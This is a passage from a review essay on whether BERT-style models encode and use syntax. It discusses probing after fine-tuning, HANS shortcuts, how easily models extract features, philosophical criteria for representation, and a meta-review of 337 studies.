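Before fine-tuning, the supervised probe did about equally well on MNLI and HANS. After fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, it did 14 points better on MNLI than on HANS. When half of the training pairs came from HANS, this gap disappeared for the supervised probe but remained for the unsupervised one.

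The gap between MNLI and HANS also develops late in the network. In the model trained on 16,000 examples, the supervised probe scored about 60% or less on both datasets up to layer 19. At layer 21, it scored 84% on MNLI and 57% on HANS. Merchant and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers.

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the shortcut is absent from the pre-trained network and emerges during fine-tuning. The starting scores of 59% and 61% are weak evidence for this, because a probe that can barely do the task can't reveal much about how the network would do it. Pre-trained DeBERTa's scores of 68% on MNLI and 70% on HANS are somewhat better evidence.

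They also conclude that the fine-tuned network retains information it doesn't use, because the supervised probe reached 72% on HANS while the model's own answers were still near chance. But every HANS template has a fixed label, so a probe trained on HANS could score above chance by recognising the templates. For instance, "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" doesn't entail that the senators ran, and a probe could learn to associate "unless" with non-entailment. The unsupervised probe, which can't learn such associations from labels, stayed at 51%.

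Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux could not fully explain the drop to 58% on HANS after 8,000 examples. The unsupervised probe's 65% on MNLI is an average of runs that ranged from 52% to 88%. They also fine-tuned only one model, and its training included no neutral pairs, although most false conclusions in HANS are neutral.

If the network's only problem is that it gives the right information too little weight, retraining its output layer should help. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this works well for image classifiers that rely on the background. These classifiers still learn to recognise the object in the foreground, and a retrained output layer can use that information. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried a variant of the method on BERT-base, accuracy on false overlap pairs rose only from 10%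 to 27%, with large differences between runs.

### Learning a feature and learning to rely on it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked whether more pre-training makes a model more likely to rely on grammar. They pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the released RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

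They fine-tuned the models on ambiguous data, in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule both predict every label. The test sentences then separate the two rules. Here is a simplified example:

| Use | Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | Some cats who are eating mice purr | No | No | 0 |
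| Test | Some cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | No | 1 |
| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr | No | Yes | 0 |

A model that learned the surface rule gets both test sentences wrong. Every sentence has one verb ending in "-ing", so the model can't rely on detecting that ending and has to work out whether the verb belongs to the main clause. Warstadt and colleagues combined four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 such tasks. They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical rule, so 1 means it always followed the grammatical rule and −1 means it always followed the surface rule.

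Warstadt and colleagues also trained each model on unambiguous data to check that it could learn each feature. The models learned most features almost perfectly, even after pre-training on only a million words. The exceptions were two grammatical features, on which models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. For each model, they left out the tasks that relied on features it couldn't learn well.

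On the ambiguous tasks, the twelve new models mostly followed the surface cue. Only the released RoBERTa consistently leaned towards grammar, and even it often followed the surface cue. The results also depended on the kind of cue, as most models ignored sentence length in favour of grammar but relied heavily on whether a sentence was capitalised like a title.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with examples in which only the grammatical rule worked. The models pre-trained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pre-trained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models pre-trained on a million words never switched completely.

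BERT learned from 3.3 billion words, so it may have learned many grammatical features but still need some counterexamples before it relies on them. Min and colleagues' result with 405 swapped sentences, about 0.1% of MNLI, is consistent with this. But the released RoBERTa also learned from different kinds of text, including news, so its advantage may not come only from the amount of data. Inference also requires much more than finding one grammatical feature, and Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data before they rely on the complex features it involves.

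### How easily a model can extract a feature

A model could have the syntax and still use a surface cue because the cue is easier to extract. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether this predicts how many counterexamples a model needs. They measured ease of extraction by Voita and Titov's description length (MDL), which is shorter for easier features, and compared the surface cue s with the grammatical feature t:

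relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

If the cue takes 50 kilobits and the grammatical feature takes 200, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio means the grammatical feature is much harder to extract than the cue.

One study used 20 datasets in which a model had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, and the noun just before its verb is singular. If all the grammatical training sentences have a singular noun there and none of the ungrammatical ones do, a model can ignore agreement and look only at that noun. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, because it also has a singular noun just before its verb but is ungrammatical.

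Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model became almost perfect. This share tended to be lower when the grammar was easier to extract relative to the cue, with a correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa. When the grammar was easier to extract than the cue, the models could learn to use it without any counterexamples.

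They had found the same pattern in an LSTM trained on sequences of ten numbers, where the misleading cue was the number 2. When the correct rule was "contains a 1", counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough. When it was "the first and last numbers are equal", the network kept making errors even with many counterexamples.

On this account, the two hypotheses about HANS differ only in degree. BERT might distinguish subjects from objects so easily that it needs only a few hundred examples, but need many more for passives. BERT-large might do better than BERT-base on the same data because syntactic information is easier to extract from it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples.

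Some correlation was likely, though, which makes the finding less impressive. To measure how easily a model could extract the grammatical feature, Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network to separate counterexamples from grammatical sentences that had the cue, which is the same distinction it later had to learn from counterexamples. They also acknowledge they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

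They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task to make syntax easier to extract. Merchant and colleagues found that training BERT as a parser raised its score for phrase types by 4 points. If Lovering and colleagues are right, such a model should need fewer counterexamples to do well on HANS. Glavaš and Vulić found that parser training made little difference on ordinary tasks, but this doesn't settle the question, because shortcuts may rarely cause errors on those tasks.

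### Results that would count against this view

Probes found most of BERT's syntactic knowledge still present after fine-tuning, as the view that fine-tuning leaves it unused requires. That view would be weaker if training on Min and colleagues' swapped sentences also helped a network that had little syntactic knowledge to begin with. The RoBERTa pre-trained on shuffled text would be a good test, since it lost most of its ability to make verbs agree. If it improved on HANS as much as a normal RoBERTa, the added examples would probably have taught both models a new rule, such as rejecting changes in word order.

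If BERT's vectors don't represent passives adequately, a probe on the pre-trained network should do poorly at identifying who helped whom in "The senators were helped by the managers". If the probe succeeded, even with verbs and nouns it hadn't been trained on, that would suggest that fine-tuning had again failed to use what BERT already represents, because the 1,215 examples were too few or of the wrong kind.

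The most direct test would be to change which noun a fine-tuned BERT encodes as the subject and check whether its answer changes. If the view is right, the change should have little effect after ordinary training on MNLI and a large effect after training with the swapped sentences. A large effect after ordinary training would mean that BERT had been using the syntax all along. If there were no effect after training with the swapped sentences, BERT's better scores would have come from something else.

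## How reviewers and philosophers reconcile the findings

Some researchers have tried to settle the conflict by sorting the existing claims. Kulmizev and Nivre argue that many studies are unclear about what they mean by syntax, which description of it they assume, and which model their results describe. Clarifying these points resolves some, but not all, of the apparent contradictions.

### Syntax and the cues that signal it

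Kulmizev and Nivre use the term "coding properties" for the cues that signal syntactic structure, such as word order and agreement. In most experiments, researchers test a model's response to one of these cues and then draw a conclusion about the structure itself.

Pre-trained BERT makes verbs agree with distant subjects, yet fine-tuned models mostly give the same answers when their input is scrambled. Kulmizev and Nivre reply that scrambling removes only one cue, word order. Given "chases the cats the dog", an English speaker can still work out that the dog does the chasing, because "chases" is singular and "cats" is plural. They also cite evidence that people process scrambled sentences much like normal ones when enough local structure survives, and that the accuracy of models fine-tuned on GLUE also depends strongly on local structure.

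So a model that tolerates scrambling doesn't necessarily lack syntax, which partly resolves the contradiction. But the models may have just recognised a few telling words instead of recovering the structure from other cues. Agreement also doesn't show which noun is the subject in "chases the cat the dog", because both nouns are singular. In the HANS pair about the doctors and the lawyer, word order is the only cue to who visited whom, and fine-tuned BERT usually gets it wrong.

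The same distinction weakens some of the favourable evidence, because agreement is only one coding property and English has little of it. In Basque, a verb can agree with its objects as well as its subject, and Kulmizev and Nivre note that models tend to struggle with richer agreement systems.

### Trees as one theory's description

Linguists disagree on how to draw syntax trees, so when a probe recovers a treebank's trees from BERT's vectors, those trees may be only one of several structures it could have recovered.

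If BERT follows a reasonable grammar of its own, that could explain why perturbed masking recovers far fewer of a treebank's links than the structural probe does. A trained probe could learn to translate BERT's grammar into the treebank's scheme, but perturbed masking has no trained probe, so it would lose points wherever the two grammars differed.

Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, compared the structures that perturbed masking extracts from BERT with Universal Dependencies trees for English. Several major differences had no counterpart in linguistic theory, so the links involved would probably still count as errors under another established annotation scheme. The choice of scheme therefore explains only part of the mismatch. The rest may come from non-grammatical effects between words, or from a way of organising sentences that no existing grammar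 describes.

The choice of scheme also matters when researchers add syntax to BERT. Training BERT to parse barely raised its scores on language-understanding tasks, which some took as a sign that the tasks don't need syntax. But Kulmizev and Nivre cite an experiment in which another team gave BERT graphs of semantic relations, such as who did what to whom. Its scores on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, rose modestly, and slightly more than with Universal Dependencies trees. So a failure with one kind of tree, added in one way, is weak evidence about sentence structure in general.

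### A language model and its fine-tuned copies

Kulmizev and Nivre insist that a fine-tuned model is not the original language model. This distinction removes the logical contradiction between BERT's high agreement scores and its low HANS scores. The two researchers make the same point about Pham and colleagues, who blamed the benchmark for their scrambling results, and Sinha and colleagues, who blamed the models. Both teams tested fine-tuned classifiers, so neither measured what a language model knows about syntax. But the distinction doesn't explain why fine-tuned copies of BERT fail on HANS, since most of the syntactic information that probes find in BERT survives training on MNLI.

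### Whether a model does, can or must learn syntax

Studies can also seem to disagree because they address different questions. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish between whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax, whether it can learn it, and whether it needs to for a particular task.

One sound positive result is enough to show that a model can learn something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. For example, Linzen and colleagues' LSTM, trained only on word prediction, did badly on hard agreement cases, but a later team got good results from LSTMs in a similar setting.

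Whether a task requires syntax is the hardest question to test. To conclude from the parser-training experiment that it doesn't, researchers would have to show that the model had learned syntax and that this knowledge affected its answers without improving them. Higher scores would show only that syntax can help. Kulmizev and Nivre think "little can be salvaged" from downstream tasks as evidence about syntax, partly for this reason and partly because the benchmarks are unreliable and it is unclear how a fine-tuned model relates to the original. They are slightly more optimistic about probes and minimal pairs.

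This verdict is too harsh on tests such as HANS. Their objections rule out using a HANS score to measure what pre-trained BERT knows, but not to find out whether a fine-tuned model takes account of subjects and objects when it judges an inference, which is what McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to test.

### What it takes to represent syntax

Even a claim about one model and one kind of tree can be ambiguous. Buder-Gröndahl, in *Linguistic representations in large language models*, argues that some readings of "linguistic representation" make it trivially true that language models have such representations, while others make it trivially false. Buder-Gröndahl's *The ambiguity of BERTology* (2023) concerns the same problem.

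"BERT represents syntax" could mean only that someone could work out a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's vectors, which is also true of an untrained network's vectors and even of the printed sentence. It could also mean that BERT contains labelled trees like the ones linguists draw, which is literally false because its vectors are just lists of numbers. Buder-Gröndahl thinks that an informative claim has to lie between these extremes and that finding one is harder than it looks. On this view, a high probe score is not evidence that BERT "represents" syntax until researchers say what they mean by the word.

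In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes a middle ground based on the philosophy of cognitive science. In her account, a pattern of activity in a network represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

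A successful probe shows that the information is there, but showing use requires altering the vectors. Harding gives the example "The man with the children ____ at us", where BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose researchers suspect that BERT uses the grammatical number of the nouns. They need an alteration a that makes probes less certain about number:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here h is the original vector, g is a probe that predicts grammatical number, and H is the uncertainty of its prediction in bits. If the probe gave "singular" a probability of 95% before the change and 50% afterwards, its uncertainty would rise from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The inequality should hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way BERT reads the vector. Otherwise, BERT might still have the information in another form.

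Probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions after the alteration as before it. If the alteration also scrambled BERT's information about the dependency tree, BERT might predict the wrong verb because of that rather than because it had lost information about number. The output also has to get worse in the expected way. If a model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, a change to 50% each would suggest that it had been using number, but a change to 99% for "was" would not, even if "was" were a worse answer.

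Harding includes misrepresentation because an account of what a model represents should explain its failures as well as its successes. She imagines a BERT fine-tuned to judge grammaticality that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would alter the vector until probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, again without changing other properties, and check whether BERT became more likely to accept the sentence.

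The experiments on BERT meet these criteria to different degrees. The phrase boundaries encoded in its last layer fall short of the criterion for use, and erasing each word's relation to its parent removed too much other information for the result to be informative. The relative-clause experiment comes closest to meeting all three criteria. Correcting the encoded clause boundary made BERT's wrong answers less likely. This resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, but a full test would also check that probes for other properties still gave the same answers after the correction.

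Harding's criteria are also relative to a task, which fits the conflicting findings on BERT. The same vector could represent a noun as the subject when BERT predicts a masked verb, but not when a fine-tuned copy judges whether one sentence follows from another, if only the first calculation uses that information.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects one of the three criteria, misrepresentation, but has nearly the same requirement for information and related requirements for use. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation. Dropping this criterion would make little difference to the verdict on BERT, because most of the disputed findings don't meet the criterion for use.

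Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the causal structure behind a system's behaviour. Evidence for such knowledge of grammar would have to show that one internal mechanism explains a range of grammatical choices. The relative-clause directions are a modest example, since those learned from one type of clause also worked on others.

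### A count of 337 articles

Graichen and colleagues instead counted the findings. They searched Google Scholar and the references of six earlier reviews for work published up to July 2025 and found 636 candidates. After removing studies of other architectures, papers without experiments and work that did not test syntax, they had 337 articles with 3,074 separate results.

Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. Of 140 mechanistic studies, which examine components such as attention heads or neurons, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues conclude that transformers encode "a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge". However, 81% of the work was purely observational, meaning that researchers never altered a model to see what would change. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included, and 69% of the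 articles cover only English.

The review also found that models do better on formal grammar than on phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning. On BLiMP, median scores were above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for binding, islands, quantifiers, negative polarity items and argument structure (the participants a verb allows). A model can choose between "has" and "have" by tracking number, but to choose between "him" and "himself" it also has to work out who the word refers to. In *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara likewise report that models encode syntax and word forms better than meaning.

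Meaning may not fully explain the gap, though, and part of the difference could be between local patterns and larger structures. Results from outside the benchmarks also suggest this. Across 76 studies and 113 languages, accuracy was above average for parts of speech and agreement but below average for hierarchical structure, which is also formal grammar. Graichen and colleagues suspect that the hierarchical category mixes too many different tests. Another limitation is that 77% of the agreement results come from a single study.

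Ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in, is an exception on BLiMP. Several models matched or beat people on it, even though it depends on meaning as well as form. But BLiMP tests only a few cases of ellipsis, and these may be easy.

### Why the count cannot settle whether BERT uses syntax

Researchers are more likely to publish positive findings, which could inflate both percentages. Suppose 100 teams looked for syntax and half found it. If all 50 successful teams published, but only 9 of the others did, 85% of the published studies would be positive. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge the bias but don't estimate its size, and nothing suggests it is this extreme. Some negative results also attract attention, as BERT's failure on HANS did.

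A review's findings also depend on which studies it includes. An earlier review, *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* by López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), covers 160 works. It left out articles with fewer than three citations, all studies of fine-tuned models, and tests that looked only at a model's output. These rules exclude most of the evidence for shortcuts. Graichen and colleagues' rules are broader, but of the 42 studies in their collection that used a benchmark, 29 used BLiMP and only one used HANS. Their percentages mostly summarise the search for syntax inside models, not the evidence for shortcuts.

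The studies are also far from independent. Many probed the same few trained networks, mostly in English, so a weakness in the method could affect a large share of them. About 125 of the probing studies were successful, but if probes can learn syntax from their own training data, repeating the procedure doesn't remove the problem. The count also doesn't distinguish between encoding syntax and using it. An experiment that recovered phrase boundaries from BERT but showed that BERT didn't use them would still count as a success.

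Graichen and colleagues found that probes succeeded about equally often for every type of grammar, although the models' accuracy varied widely between types. They take this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' finding that probe scores don't predict models' grammatical choices.

Counting only experiments that alter the model would come closer to showing whether a model uses syntactic knowledge, but there are too few of them so far. The wider group of 140 mechanistic papers used more than 80 methods. When Graichen and colleagues divided those papers by method and type of grammar, the groups were too small and too varied to combine. The researchers instead counted how many papers reported evidence of syntactic knowledge, so the 79% depends on each paper's standard of evidence.
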